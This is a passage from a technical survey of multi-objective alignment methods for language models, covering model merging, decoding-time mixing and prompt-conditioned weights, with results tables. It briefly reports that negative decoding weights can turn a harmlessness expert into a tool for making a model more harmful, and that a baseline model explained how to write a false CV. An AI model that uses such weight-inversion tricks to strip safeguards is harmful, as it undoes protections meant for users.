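With two objectives and b = 0.6, the experts are trained at weights (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). A user who asks for (0.6, 0.4) gets the first expert unchanged, and one who asks for (0.5, 0.5) gets an even mix of the two. For (0.8, 0.2) the coefficients are 2 and −1, so the merge goes from the second expert to the first and then the same distance beyond it. Neither hypothesis behind rewarded soups covers this extrapolation, because both assume non-negative coefficients.

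Working through the two-parameter example at other weights shows the cost. The table gives the shortfall in the weighted sum compared with the optimum.

| Weights on r₁, r₂ | Rewarded soup, λ = w | Rewarded soup, best λ | Bone Soup, b = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.87 |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.001 |
| 0.2, 0.8 | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.22 |

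Bone Soup does much better than rewarded soups when the weight is spread across objectives, but worse when all the weight is on one objective, where rewarded soups use an expert trained for that exact weighting. A larger b moves Bone Soup's experts closer to these single-objective weightings.

In experiments on long answers to factual questions, extrapolated models outperformed experts trained on a single reward, even on that reward. Xie and colleagues attribute this to instability in training the experts. When they trained on factuality alone, the model drifted quickly from its starting point and they had to stop training early. Training on a mixture of rewards was steadier and produced higher factuality, even though factuality had less weight.

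On hypervolume, where higher is better, Bone Soups scored 1.24 and rewarded soups 1.06 for helpfulness and harmlessness with Llama-2 7B. For factuality and relevance with T5-large, the scores were 0.35 and 0.28. Xie and colleagues also tried eight other matrices for the training weights, and all of them beat rewarded soups on all three pairs of objectives in the long-answer task. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from training on mixed rewards rather than from the exact choice of matrix.

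Solving for λ also matters. Merging the same experts with λ = w gave worse results than rewarded soups for the factuality and completeness pair, and only slightly better results for the other two pairs. With b = 0.6, setting λ = w maps every request to weights between (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4), so a user who asks for factuality alone gets a model trained with 40% of the weight on another objective.

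Bone Soups takes more compute than rewarded soups because the developer must choose b. Xie and colleagues tried 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, training with each value for 20% of the usual steps, which increases training compute by up to 60%. They also moved the merged models further from the starting model, by an amount chosen on validation data. This step improved the front for helpfulness and harmlessness, and could also be applied to rewarded soups. They evaluated the models only with reward models and GPT-4, not with human raters.

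### Preference Vector: directions with adjustable strength

Because the coefficients in a rewarded soup sum to one, adding an expert dilutes the others. An even soup of two experts applies only half of the change that training made to each. Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, drop this constraint. For each objective they train one model with DPO on human comparisons and another on the same comparisons with the labels swapped. Subtracting the parameters of the second model from those of the first gives a preference vector φ, and the merged model is:

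θ = θ_start + s₁φ₁ + s₂φ₂

The coefficients s₁ and s₂ can be any size, and both are 1 in the main experiments. If the swapped-label model moves as far as the normal one in the opposite direction, φ is twice the change that ordinary training makes. With both coefficients at 1, the merged model therefore moves four times as far along each direction as an even soup does. The ratio of the coefficients sets the trade-off and their overall size sets the strength, much as the weights divided by β do in the closed-form solution. A user's weights that sum to one fix only the ratio, so someone must still choose the strength.

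Liang and colleagues compared Preference Vector with rewarded soups on three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. It scored higher for helpfulness and lower for harmlessness on all three. With Llama 3.1 8B, for example, it scored 2.00 for helpfulness and 3.25 for harmlessness, while the soup scored 1.81 and 5.57. The soup's experts were trained with PPO rather than DPO, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the merging rule. Preference Vector also doubles the number of training runs, and one of the extra models is deliberately trained to be harmful.

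### Hierarchical Experts: merging by region and by input

According to the quadratic analysis, the weak point is using a single set of coefficients for the whole network. *Multi-Objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with HoE, a system that can use different mixtures in different parts of the network and for different inputs.

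HoE subtracts the base model's parameters from those of each existing single-objective model and compresses the difference into an adapter. Adding the adapters' outputs in fixed proportions would be equivalent to averaging the parameter changes, which Li and colleagues argue is least reliable for intermediate preference weights such as (0.5, 0.5). They therefore create extra adapters for these weights, using merging rules that strengthen parameter changes useful to all objectives and suppress conflicting ones.

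They also train small routers, each for a particular weight vector. In each block, a router takes the network's internal state as input and sets how much each nearby adapter contributes. The adapters stay frozen, whereas some other methods train adapters jointly across many weights.

To serve a user, HoE finds the nearest weight vectors for which it has an adapter or router and writes the user's weights as a mixture of them. Suppose a user wants 5/9 helpfulness, 3/9 harmlessness and 1/9 humour. HoE can express this as:

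(2/9)·(1, 0, 0) + (4/9)·(1/2, 1/2, 0) + (3/9)·(1/3, 1/3, 1/3)

These proportions determine how much each selected expert contributes.

Li and colleagues describe HoE as free of model training, but its routers are trained with PPO, and it needs experts that have already been trained. The routers are also trained with Chebyshev scalarisation, so their weights do not specify how much of one reward is worth a given amount of another.

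In an earlier version under the same title, Li, Du and colleagues (2025) tested which parts of the system matter. Adding one adapter for an intermediate weighting improved results greatly near that weighting but little elsewhere. Also adding one router filled in most of the remaining front. Two extra adapters came close to separately trained models but used more parameters.

On HelpSteer, a dataset that scores responses on five qualities, HoE beat rewarded soups on every quality at each of three weightings, but changing the weights had less effect on its scores. When the weights on complexity and verbosity rose from 0.2 to 0.33 each, HoE's scores on those qualities rose by 0.4 and 1.8 points, compared with 3.2 and 2.4 for rewarded soups.

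## Can the weights be applied while the text is being generated?

Merging fixes the balance between objectives in the model's parameters before generation begins. In *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) instead keep the experts separate and combine their next-token probabilities during generation. Their method, multi-objective decoding (MOD), is exactly justified for whole responses if the experts are ideal, but it is an approximation when the model generates one token at a time.

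### Multiplying the experts

Suppose each expert is the KL-penalised optimum for its own reward, and all the experts share the same reference model and β:

π_i(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r_i(x,y)/β) / Z_i(x)

Raise each expert's probability to the power of its weight and multiply the results:

π₁^w₁ · … · π_M^w_M = π_ref^(w₁ + … + w_M) · exp((w₁r₁ + … + w_M r_M)/β) / (Z₁^w₁ · … · Z_M^w_M)

The weights sum to one, so π_ref appears once. The Z terms are the same for every response to a prompt, so they cancel when we rescale the probabilities to sum to one. The result is π_ref·exp(r_w/β)/Z, where Z is the new normalizing constant. This is the optimal policy for the weighted reward.

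The original three replies from the section on combining rewards show the effect. They scored A = (8, 2), B = (5, 6) and C = (1, 9) for helpfulness and harmlessness. With a uniform reference model, β = 1 and equal weights, the probabilities are:

| Reply | Helpfulness expert | Harmlessness expert | Rescaled product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, full answer | 95.2% | 0.1% | 27% |
| B, compromise | 4.7% | 4.7% | 45% |
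| C, refusal | 0.1% | 95.2% | 27% |

Picking one expert at random for each request would produce the compromise less than 5% of the time. Taking the product of the experts' probabilities makes the compromise the most common reply, because a very low probability from either expert sharply lowers a reply's combined probability.

Unlike in a rewarded soup, the weights still act as an exchange rate between rewards, but only if the experts are trained with the same β. If a developer trains the helpfulness expert with β = 0.1 and the harmlessness expert with β = 0.5, a point of helpfulness counts five times as much as a point of harmlessness in the product at equal weights.

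The derivation also depends on having a penalty. Shi and colleagues give an example with four responses and no penalty. The first response scores 1 on the first reward and −1 on the second, and the second response scores the reverse. The third scores 0.5 on both rewards, and the fourth scores 0 on both. At equal weights, the third response is best. But each unpenalised expert always produces the response that scores highest on its own reward, so the experts' outputs don't distinguish the third response from the fourth. The KL penalty keeps some probability on every response the reference model can produce, and MOD uses those small probabilities to distinguish such responses.

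### From whole responses to single tokens

No one can list every possible response, so in practice the product has to work on the next token:

score of token s = π₁(s | text so far)^w₁ · … · π_M(s | text so far)^w_M

Suppose every response has two tokens, first "Yes" or "Maybe" and then "if" or "but". Both experts start with "Yes" half the time. After "Yes", the helpfulness expert continues with "if" 90% of the time, and the harmlessness expert continues with "but" 90% of the time. After "Maybe", both experts choose each continuation half the time. The experts have equal weights, so we combine their probabilities by multiplying them and taking the square root.

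| Response | Helpfulness expert | Harmlessness expert | Product | Exact optimum | Token by token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes if | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 18.75% | 25% |
| Yes but | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 18.75% | 25% |
| Maybe if | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 31.25% | 25% |
| Maybe but | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 31.25% | 25% |

The exact optimum starts with "Maybe" 62.5% of the time, but sampling token by token does so only 50% of the time. The optimum favors "Maybe" because every response that starts with "Yes" does badly on one objective. The experts agree about the first token, so "Yes" and "Maybe" get equal scores. After "Yes", the scores for the second token are 0.3 and 0.3, and rescaling them to sum to one discards their original sum of 0.6. To sample exactly, the decoder would have to multiply the score of "Yes" by that 0.6 before choosing the first token. For a real response, calculating this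 factor means adding up the products over every possible continuation.

Shi and colleagues avoid the rescaling by searching for a single high-scoring response instead of sampling. The response with the highest product is the most probable one under the reference model among all responses with at least as high a weighted reward. But greedy search, which takes the best token at each step, may miss this response. If both experts in the example started with "Yes" 52% of the time, greedy search would choose "Yes" and finish with a product of 0.156, although starting with "Maybe" leads to 0.24. Beam search, which keeps several partial responses, would find the better response here. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that working token by token may lower performance.

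Real experts are also imperfect. Shi and colleagues prove that if every expert's log-probability for every response is off by at most L, the penalised weighted reward falls by at most 2·e^C·L, where C bounds the experts' divergence from the reference model. The bound applies to the exact product over whole responses. L is also measured over whole responses, so errors of 0.01 per token could add up to 3 over 300 tokens.

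### What MOD requires and how it performed

The experts must split text into the same tokens, because otherwise their probabilities would be for different pieces of text. They can differ in size and architecture, whereas merging requires both to match. Storing the experts as adapters on one base model saves memory, but every expert must still process every token.

In 2024, Shi and colleagues tested MOD on Llama-2 7B models trained with PPO. For Reddit summaries, its front was generally above those of rewarded soups and multi-objective RLHF. For assistant dialogue, MOD beat rewarded soups on every pair of objectives, and its overall reward was 12.8% higher when three objectives had equal weights. MOD did worse than multi-objective RLHF at balancing harmlessness and humour, and slightly worse than MODPO on safety.

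MOD also accepts negative weights, as long as the weights sum to one. Changing the weights on helpfulness and harmlessness from (1, 0) to (4, −3) lowered the harmlessness score from −8.26 to −13.78, so an expert trained to be harmless can be used to make another model more harmful. Merging with similarly extreme weights produced one word over and over.

A looser test combined a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter models, one trained for safety and one for general quality. With 75% of the weight on the coding model, the combination scored 45.1% on coding, compared with 41.7% for the coding model alone. With roughly equal weights it scored 22.0%, lower than any of the three models alone. Because the models differ in size and training method, the conditions of the derivation do not hold, and the weights control the output only roughly.

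### GenARM: guiding a frozen model with token-level rewards

MOD needs an expert as large as the model it serves. It takes less compute to leave a large base model unchanged and train a small reward model to guide it. Ordinary reward models are hard to use this way because they score finished responses, while the decoder has to choose the next token.

*GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024) compared existing solutions. ARGS scores unfinished text with an ordinary reward model, which was not trained on such text. In long responses, ARGS's output often turned to gibberish. Transfer-Q continues the text from each of ten candidate tokens and scores the results. Generating 128 tokens with 7-billion-parameter models took ARGS 7.7 seconds and Transfer-Q 130.5 seconds, even though Transfer-Q extended each candidate by only 20 tokens.

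GenARM took 7.3 seconds. Its reward model is itself a language model, π_r, and the reward of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities:

r(x,y) = Σ_t log π_r(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1})

Developers train it on ordinary comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss. The form looks restrictive but, as with DPO, it can express any reward up to a shift that depends only on the prompt. With one reward model per objective, the decoder chooses the next token with probability proportional to:

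π_base(y_t | …) · π_r1(y_t | …)^(w₁/β) · … · π_rM(y_t | …)^(w_M/β)

This rule relies on the same token-by-token approximation as MOD. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, GenARM won 65% and lost 26% against ARGS, and won 48% and lost 45% against DPO. A 7-billion-parameter reward model guiding a 70-billion-parameter model recovered more than 70% of the improvement that DPO achieved by training the large model directly.

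For helpfulness and harmlessness, GenARM had a better front than rewarded soups and a similar one to multi-objective RLHF. However, Xu and colleagues varied the helpfulness exponent from 0 to 1 and set the harmlessness exponent to five times the remainder, so the midpoint was (0.5, 2.5) rather than (0.5, 0.5). They had also trained the two reward models with different scaling constants, 0.5 for helpfulness and 0.01 for harmlessness. Someone must therefore calibrate the exponents before a user's weights mean what the user intends.

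### PARM: one reward model that takes the weights as input

GenARM needs a separate reward model for each objective. *PARM* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) replaces these with a single reward model that takes the weights w as input. Its adapter has a shared part and a part that a small linear layer computes from w. According to *UniARM* (2026), a later method of the same kind, GenARM combines the trained reward models, while PARM combines parameters inside one model.

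At each training step, Lin and colleagues draw a random weight vector, set the adapter to match it and minimise the weighted sum of the objectives' comparison losses. The weights apply to losses, as in RACO, rather than to rewards.

PARM was tested on Alpaca-7B at eleven weightings of helpfulness and harmlessness. For each weighting, the two scores were multiplied by the requested weights and added together. The last column of the table gives the average of these sums.

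| Method | Hypervolume | Average weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 69.8 | 1.40 |
| MOD | 90.0 | 2.15 |
| GenARM | 99.3 | 0.80 |
| PARM | 113.4 | 2.59 |

GenARM reached better trade-offs than MOD, but apparently not at the weights that should have produced them. Lin and colleagues attribute this to training its reward models separately. Poor calibration may also have contributed, because Lin and colleagues used exponents that sum to one instead of the adjusted exponents Xu and colleagues had chosen. They also trained PARM for two epochs and each of GenARM's reward models for one.

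With three objectives and equal training lengths, PARM beat GenARM by a larger margin, with a hypervolume of 82.1 against 44.4. In that test, reward models with 1.1 billion parameters guided a 7-billion-parameter model.

### MATO: rewards from the model's response to instructions

PARM still needs comparisons for every objective before training. Luo, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *MATO*, dispense with training altogether. The user describes each objective in words, such as "use concise language", and gives it an initial weight. MATO then estimates the reward of each token by running the same model with and without the description, c_k:

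estimated reward = β·log( π_base(token | text so far, c_k) / π_base(token | text so far) )

If asking for concise language makes a token more likely, that token gets a positive reward for concision. The formula is the DPO inversion, with a prompted copy of the model in place of a trained expert. The reward estimate is limited by how well the model understands the instruction. With Qwen3-8B, the ranking of objectives based on these estimates agreed with GPT-4o's 72% of the time.

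For each new token, MATO goes through four steps:

1. Add up each objective's estimated rewards over the text so far, giving R₁, …, R_M.
2. Multiply each initial weight w_k by exp(−R_k/τ), then rescale the weights to sum to one. Objectives that have earned less gain weight.
3. Combine the prompted copies as in MOD, using the updated weights, and multiply by the probabilities from one further copy whose prompt lists all the objectives and their initial weights.
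4. Push the result further from the unprompted model's probabilities in up to 80 small updates, with a penalty for moving too far, and sample the token.

The main test used 945 questions, each with four preferences, and GPT-4o scored each response from 1 to 5 on every preference. With Qwen3-8B, MATO's average score was 4.30, and its average for the lowest-scoring preference in each response was 3.42. Simply listing the preferences in the prompt gave 4.19 and 3.23. OPAD, a decoding method that treats all the preferences as one instruction, gave 4.28 and 3.39, so MATO's advantage was tiny. The gap grew with more preferences, and at ten, MATO averaged 3.15 and OPAD 2.99.

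### The cost of each token

The methods move different amounts of work from training to inference. For M objectives:

| Method | Models to train | Model runs per token |
|---|---|---|
| MOD | M experts | M experts |
| GenARM | M reward models | base model + M reward models |
| PARM | 1 reward model | base model + 1 reward model |
| MATO | none | M + 2 runs of the base model |

Lin and colleagues claim that PARM makes inference M times faster than GenARM, where M is the number of objectives. In their own test with three objectives, generating 512 tokens took 39.0 seconds with PARM and 48.4 with GenARM, a saving of 19%. Both methods also have to run the base model, which in this test was much larger than the reward models. Even if the reward models were as large as the base model, PARM would need two model runs per token and GenARM four, so PARM would be at most twice as fast.

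MATO took 0.16 seconds per token with two objectives and 0.56 with ten, compared with 0.06 for listing the preferences in the prompt. Running the copies in parallel cut this to 0.12 to 0.15 seconds, but the model still does all the extra computation. Luo and colleagues suggest that plain prompting may be better for two to four objectives when speed matters.

### Do changing weights still honour the user's weights?

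MOD and GenARM hold the weights fixed throughout a response, while MATO starts with them and updates them as it generates the text. Suppose a user asks for weights of 0.8 on expertise and 0.2 on accessibility, and τ is 1, the value Luo and colleagues use. The table shows the updated weights as expertise accumulates more reward than accessibility.

| Lead of expertise | Weight on expertise | Weight on accessibility |
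|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 1.39 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.83 |

An average lead of 0.01 per token would cancel the user's priority after 139 tokens. A larger τ slows the change, and an infinite τ would keep the weights fixed. As τ approaches zero, all the weight goes to whichever objective has the lowest total reward so far. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) takes a similar approach, optimising the worst-served objective without any stated weights.

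The rule implies a different meaning for the weights. If giving an objective more weight makes its reward grow faster, the updated weights should drift towards a balance at which both rewards grow at the same rate. At that balance, the user who asked for 0.8 and 0.2 gets a lead for expertise that is τ·log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 points larger than it would be for a user who asked for equal weights. This difference is the same in a response of 200 tokens or 2,000, so the stated priority has less effect per token as the response gets longer. The fixed prompt in step 3 partly counteracts this, because it repeats the original weights in words.

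The estimated rewards may also not be comparable across objectives. An instruction to be cheerful may change the probabilities of many words, while an instruction to be accurate may change few. Accuracy would then accumulate little estimated reward, so the method would increase its weight even if the response were already accurate. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are not calibrated across objectives.

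Their evidence suggests that the user's weights still have some effect. In one example with weights of 0.2 on evidence and 0.8 on implications, the estimated reward for implications soon rose above the one for evidence and stayed higher. They also varied the weights on helpfulness and humour in steps of 0.2, and MATO had a better front than the other training-free methods. Asked for a story about nuclear physics with a weight of 0.7 on humour, MATO wrote about a scientist trying to turn breakfast cereal into energy. MOD and the other trained methods scored lower overall, but their results were spread more evenly along the front.

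Replacing the running total in step 1 with a moving average would keep the weights closer to the user's, because an average does not grow with the length of the response. On 100 questions with Qwen3-0.6B, this change raised the average score from 2.76 to 2.88 and the average lowest score from 1.87 to 1.90. Like the rest of the main test, those questions weighted all preferences equally, so the scores cannot show whether MATO follows unequal weights.

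## Can one model learn to follow weights written in its prompt?

A single model that reads the user's numbers from its prompt needs no merging and no extra models during generation. Developers have tried both target scores, such as "helpfulness 4 out of 5", which specify the result the user wants, and preference weights, such as "80% harmless, 20% helpful", for which the model has to find the best result.

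The three replies from earlier sections illustrate the difference between targets and weights. Their scores for helpfulness and harmlessness are A = (8, 2), B = (5, 6) and C = (1, 9). A user who sets targets of (5, 6) gets B. A user who sets targets of (8, 9) is asking for a reply that doesn't exist, and the model can't tell from the targets which score to give up. Weights avoid this problem because some reply always has the highest weighted sum. But if B's scores drop to (4, 5), it no longer has the highest sum under any weights, while a user can still get it by setting targets of (4, 5).

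### SteerLM: writing target scores in the prompt

Dong and colleagues introduced SteerLM in 2023 as an alternative to RLHF. *HelpSteer* (2023) and *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) describe its steps:

1. Train a model on human ratings to predict a response's score on attributes such as quality, humour and helpfulness.
2. Use this model to score the responses in existing datasets.
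3. Write the scores into each prompt and fine-tune a language model to reproduce the response that earned them.
4. Optionally, sample new responses from the trained model and fine-tune it once more.

The user then writes the desired scores in the prompt. *Steerable by Design* (2026) still uses this format as a baseline, fine-tuning a 2.8-billion-parameter model on 361,018 conversations with attributes and levels written this way.

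Step 3 teaches the model to copy responses that came with certain scores. It never checks whether a new response earns the scores in the prompt, a weakness that *HelpSteer2* (2024) tries to correct with SteerLM 2.0. By Bayes' rule, the ideal model for requested attributes a is:

P(y|a,x) ∝ P(a|x,y)·P(y|x)

The factor P(a|x,y) is the reward model's estimate of how likely response y is to have the attributes a. SteerLM 2.0 samples several responses from the original SteerLM model and trains on them with a KL loss that moves the model towards this distribution.

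The correction doesn't help when no response can have the requested combination of scores. Wang and colleagues give the example of asking for a summary of *Romeo and Juliet* with a helpfulness of 10 and a verbosity of 1. If no response to that prompt has those scores, the model has no example to follow and its output may be uncontrolled.

### Controllable Preference Optimization: aiming for a score

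Guo, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Preference Optimization*, added a second training stage that does check the result. They first fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 114,000 examples, with tags such as "Helpfulness: 5" in the prompts that had ratings. They then ran DPO on 120,000 pairs of responses, choosing the preferred response by a score R = ω₁g₁ + … + ω_M g_M, where:

- g_i = −λ_i·|p_i − c_i| if the prompt sets a target c_i for objective i
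- g_i = p_i if it does not

Here p_i is the response's score on objective i, and ω_i and λ_i are weights chosen by the developer. Suppose the prompt sets a helpfulness target of 3 and no target for honesty, with ω = (0.5, 0.5) and λ = 1. A response scoring 3 for helpfulness and 4 for honesty gets R = 2. A response scoring 5 on both is better on both objectives but gets only R = 1.5, because it overshoots the helpfulness target. If the objectives had only positive weights and no targets, a higher score would always increase the reward.

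GPT-4 rated the trained models from 1 to 10 on a separate benchmark for each objective. Curry-DPO in the table is a variant of DPO that orders its training pairs from easy to hard.

| Model | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 5.99 | 8.02 | 5.14 | 6.38 |
| Curry-DPO | 6.90 | 8.22 | 5.02 | 6.71 |
| Tag "Helpfulness: 5" | 7.11 | 8.30 | 3.37 | 6.26 |
| Tag "Honesty: 5" | 6.22 | 8.66 | 5.27 | 6.71 |
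| Tag "Harmlessness: 5" | 4.09 | 6.37 | 7.30 | 5.92 |
| A different tag for each benchmark | 7.11 | 8.66 | 7.30 | 7.69 |

The tags clearly change the model's behaviour. But the headline average of 7.69 uses the best tag for each benchmark, and no single tag beats Curry-DPO on average. To match 7.69, a developer would have to recognise the kind of request before choosing the tag. That would be hard on the harmlessness benchmark, which consists of jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards).

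### Rewards-in-Context: turning weights into targets

A user may care mostly about harmlessness without knowing what score to ask for. *Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) kept target scores in the prompt but added a formula that calculates them from the user's weights. Its method, RiC, trains the model in two stages.

In the offline stage, reward models score every response in an existing dataset. The developer standardises the scores for each reward, rounds them to one decimal place, writes them after the prompt, and fine-tunes the model to reproduce the response. Bad responses stay in the data, so the model also learns what kinds of response get low scores.

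**Online stage.** Few responses in the dataset score near the Pareto front, so the model has seen few examples of the results users want most. RiC therefore generates more:

1. Pick prompts at random. Set the target to the maximum on every objective except one, and to a random value on that one.
2. Generate responses to these prompts and score them.
3. Discard each response that is at or below a threshold, such as the 70th percentile, on every objective.
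4. Fine-tune on the remaining responses, together with original responses that pass the same filter.

The filter favours lopsided responses. It keeps a response at the 71st percentile for helpfulness and the 5th for harmlessness but discards one at the 69th percentile for both.

**Conversion.** When the model is in use, RiC turns each weight w_i into a number z_i between 0 and 1, which says how far up the reward's range to aim:

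target_i = min_i + z_i·(max_i − min_i)

The simplest choice is z_i = w_i, but equal weights then ask for only half of the range on both of two objectives, even if the model could do better. Yang and colleagues instead choose the z_i that maximise w₁z₁ + … + w_M z_M, subject to a limit that stands in for the unknown Pareto front: z₁^p + … + z_M^p ≤ 1. The solution is:

z_i = w_i^(1/(p−1)) / ( Σ_j w_j^(p/(p−1)) )^(1/p)

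As p goes to infinity, the constraint only requires each z_i to be at most 1, so the best choice is the maximum on every objective, whatever the weights. Yang and colleagues therefore use a different rule for this case so that the weights still affect the targets: z_i = 1 if w_i is at least 1/M, and z_i = M·w_i otherwise. The table shows the targets for two rewards that both range from −2 to 2.

| Weights | z_i = w_i | p = 2 | Substitute for p = ∞ |
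|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 0.8, 0.8 | 2, 2 |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 1.2, −1.2 | 1.9, −1.0 | 2, −0.4 |
| 1, 0 | 2, −2 | 2, −2 | 2, −2 |

Results varied little with p, so Yang and colleagues chose the substitute rule for its simplicity. At equal weights, the rule sets the target for both objectives to the highest score, which no response can reach if the two conflict. RiC then depends on the model responding sensibly to targets that no response in its training data met. In their test with a single reward, the rewards obtained rose with the rewards requested, which is some evidence that it can.

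RiC also needs the range of every reward for this conversion, because a weight has no units and a target is a score on a particular reward model's scale. The minimum and maximum come from the training data, so RiC is as sensitive to responses with extreme scores as min-max rescaling is. If a single training response scored −6 on the second objective, the target for that objective at weights of (0.8, 0.2) would fall from −0.4 to −2.8, and the same weights would produce a much worse result.

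Yang and colleagues report better fronts than rewarded soups and multi-objective RLHF, with about 10% of the GPU hours of the latter.

### Directional Preference Alignment: keeping the best response for each weighting

Wang and colleagues put the weights themselves in the prompt, as the unit-length vector v described earlier. They trained Mistral-7B by rejection sampling, which is simpler than PPO:

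1. Draw a prompt and a random preference vector v.
2. Generate 16 responses with v in the prompt, and score each on every objective.
3. Keep the response with the highest weighted sum and discard the other 15.
4. After doing this for many prompts, fine-tune the model to reproduce the kept responses, with v in the prompt.
5. Repeat from step 1 with the new model generating the responses.

Wang and colleagues ran four rounds, each taking about 60 GPU hours, with five preference vectors per prompt. Each round restarted from the same supervised checkpoint and used the half of the prompts that the previous round had not used. To limit forgetting, they included original responses as about 15% of the training data. The starting model could not adjust its responses to numbers in its prompt, so for the first round they trained a SteerLM model and sampled 80 responses per prompt across a range of target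 scores.

The two objectives were helpfulness and verbosity. More helpful responses tend to be longer, so training for helpfulness alone makes a model wordier. Wang and colleagues therefore sampled verbosity weights only between −0.71 and 0. They never trained the model on requests for more detail, such as v = (0.8, 0.6), although the notation allows them.

On 2,000 validation prompts, the trained model's front lay outside those of SteerLM and of Zephyr-β, a version of Mistral-7B trained with DPO, after the first round, and each later round improved on the one before. The same reward model produced these scores and selected the training responses. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4-turbo compares responses to 805 prompts with reference answers, the model beat SteerLM but was only competitive with Zephyr-β. Wang and colleagues suggest that their reward model and GPT-4-turbo have different preferences.

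### MO-ODPO: ranking pairs by weighted reward

Rejection sampling learns only from the winning responses. Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, introduced MO-ODPO, which also learns from the losing ones:

1. Draw random weights, round them to one decimal place and write them in the prompt, for example "Helpfulness: 0.8, Harmlessness: 0.2".
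2. Generate two responses with the current model.
3. Score both with the reward models, which receive the prompt without the weights. Each reward runs from roughly 0 to 1.
4. Label the response with the higher weighted sum as preferred, and update the model with the DPO loss.

Suppose the two responses score (0.9, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.7) for helpfulness and harmlessness. The first wins when the helpfulness weight is above 4/7, or about 0.57, and the second wins below that. The same pair can therefore have opposite labels under different weights, and the model can fit both labels only by using the weights in its prompt. If one response is better on both objectives, it wins at every weighting, and the model learns nothing about the weights from that pair.

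The label also records only which response has the higher weighted sum, so a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 0.5. The size of a trade-off therefore affects training only through how often each response wins.

Gupta and colleagues trained PaLM 2 XS, a small Google model, on assistant dialogue and Reddit summaries. MO-ODPO's front dominated those of rewarded soups, RiC and a model trained by reinforcement learning with weights in its prompt. Soups of experts trained with online DPO scored higher on each objective alone but gave worse trade-offs between objectives. MO-ODPO's front spread gradually with more training, while RiC's front spread early and then stopped improving.

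In one dialogue prompt, the user asked how to use a fake identity to get a job as a bank teller. With a helpfulness weight of 0.8, MO-ODPO's model advised against it and listed the risks, while the reinforcement-learning baseline explained how to write a false CV. With a helpfulness weight of 0.2, both models refused.

Lee and colleagues could not reproduce MO-ODPO's spread with LLaMA-2-7B and adapters. The fronts stayed collapsed even after they tuned the settings, and training for more epochs moved the fronts outwards without widening them. Gupta and colleagues had trained all of their model's parameters, and for longer. Lee and colleagues treat the collapse as a property of their set-up rather than of MO-ODPO, and suspect that the method works best when the starting model already produces responses that differ clearly on both objectives.

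### MOC: weights that are also targets

He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, trained a model with PPO and the weights in its prompt, but gave the weights a second function. Their method, MOC, approximately maximises:

c₁·(w₁R₁ + … + w_M R_M) − c₂·max(0, MSE(R, w) − φ)

R is the vector of average rewards, MSE(R, w) is the average squared difference between the rewards and the weights, and φ is a tolerance. The first term is the usual weighted sum. The second is a penalty that pulls each reward towards its own weight, so a weight of 0.8 is also a target score of 0.8. At every step, MOC recalculates c₁ and c₂ with a low-compute version of multiple-gradient descent, the method GAPO is based on.

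With two objectives, the two terms together give objective i an effective weight of c₁w_i − c₂(R_i − w_i) whenever the penalty applies. Suppose the user asks for (0.8, 0.2), the average rewards are (1.5, 0.5), and c₁ and c₂ are both 0.5. The effective weights are then 0.05 and −0.05, so training pushes the second reward down even though the user gave it a positive weight. He and colleagues accept this consequence, arguing that a controllable model should match the user's request and that a higher reward is not always better. But their argument holds only if the rewards are on a scale where 0.8 and 0.2 are sensible scores.

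Targets do help where weighted sums give abrupt changes. In a toy task where a simulated fisherman could fish or gather wood, PPO on a weighted sum usually favoured one activity, while MOC produced mixtures close to the requested proportions.

He and colleagues also trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on helpfulness paired with humour or harmlessness. They measured how closely the order of the outcomes matched the order of the weights, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when the orders agree completely.

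| Method | Kendall's tau: humour / harmlessness | Hypervolume: humour / harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| MOC | 1.00 / 1.00 | 14.2 / 10.2 |
| RiC | 0.78 / 0.91 | 6.7 / 9.3 |
| Multi-objective RLHF | 1.00 / 1.00 | 6.8 / 9.0 |
| Rewarded soups | 1.00 / 0.96 | 6.1 / 8.9 |

MOC and rewarded soups have similar Kendall's tau scores, but this metric does not measure whether changing a weight had an effect of the right size. The hypervolume gap for humour is large. Part of the gap to multi-objective RLHF may come from the number of weightings, since He and colleagues ran that method at five and the others at eleven. MOC also handled weights that were not used in training, and its outcomes dominated RiC's in most of those tests.

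### Meta-Aligner: revising the weights to fit the responses

A model asked for an even balance may produce a response that is mostly harmless. That response is a poor example of an even balance, but it could be a good example of a different weighting. *Meta-Aligner* uses this idea in a method called MEAL, which trains a second, smaller network to propose weights for each prompt:

1. The small network reads the prompt and proposes weights.
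2. The language model generates responses under those weights. Reward models score them, and MEAL keeps the best 70%.
3. MEAL updates the language model to make the kept responses more likely under the proposed weights.
4. It then updates the small network towards weights that make the kept responses more likely, and towards weights calculated from the rewards.

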